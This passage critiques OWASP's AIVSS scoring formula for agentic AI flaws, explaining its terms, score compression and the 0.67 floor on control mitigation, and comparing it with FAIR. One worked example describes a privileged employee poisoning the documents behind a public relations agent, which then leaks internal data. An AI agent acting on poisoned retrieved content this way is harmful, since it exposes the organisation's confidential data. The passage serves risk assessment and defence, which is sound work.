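AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. *T* is 0.5 if the flaw has no known exploit, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration and 1 if attackers are already exploiting it. *M* falls from 1 to 0.67 as the controls get stronger.

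In one of OWASP's examples, which is close to corpus poisoning, an employee with high privileges poisons the documents behind a public relations agent, and the agent then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8 and *F* is 7.5, so the final score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9. This moves the flaw from Medium to High.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores don't measure financial loss and that analysts should treat scores in the same severity band as equal. By that rule, AIVSS hardly ranks the first seven of its own examples, because six of them are Critical. The seven have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores run only from 8.9 to 10.0, since the formula pushes every score towards 10.

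Because *M* cannot fall below 0.67, even the strongest controls can reduce an AIVSS score by only a third, which would take the poisoning example from 8.9 to 5.9. A company that used AIVSS to compare controls would therefore see little difference between a good one and an excellent one. Under FAIR, a control that stopped 99% of the losses would cut the expected loss by 99%. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional and justifies it by the unpredictability of agents.

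AIVSS is more useful for choosing what kind of fix to make. If a flaw has a low CVSS score and a high AIVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy rather than focusing on the flaw. Even this use doesn't suit Row C very well, because the supplier has a valid login, the assistant quotes the document correctly, and there may be no software flaw to score.
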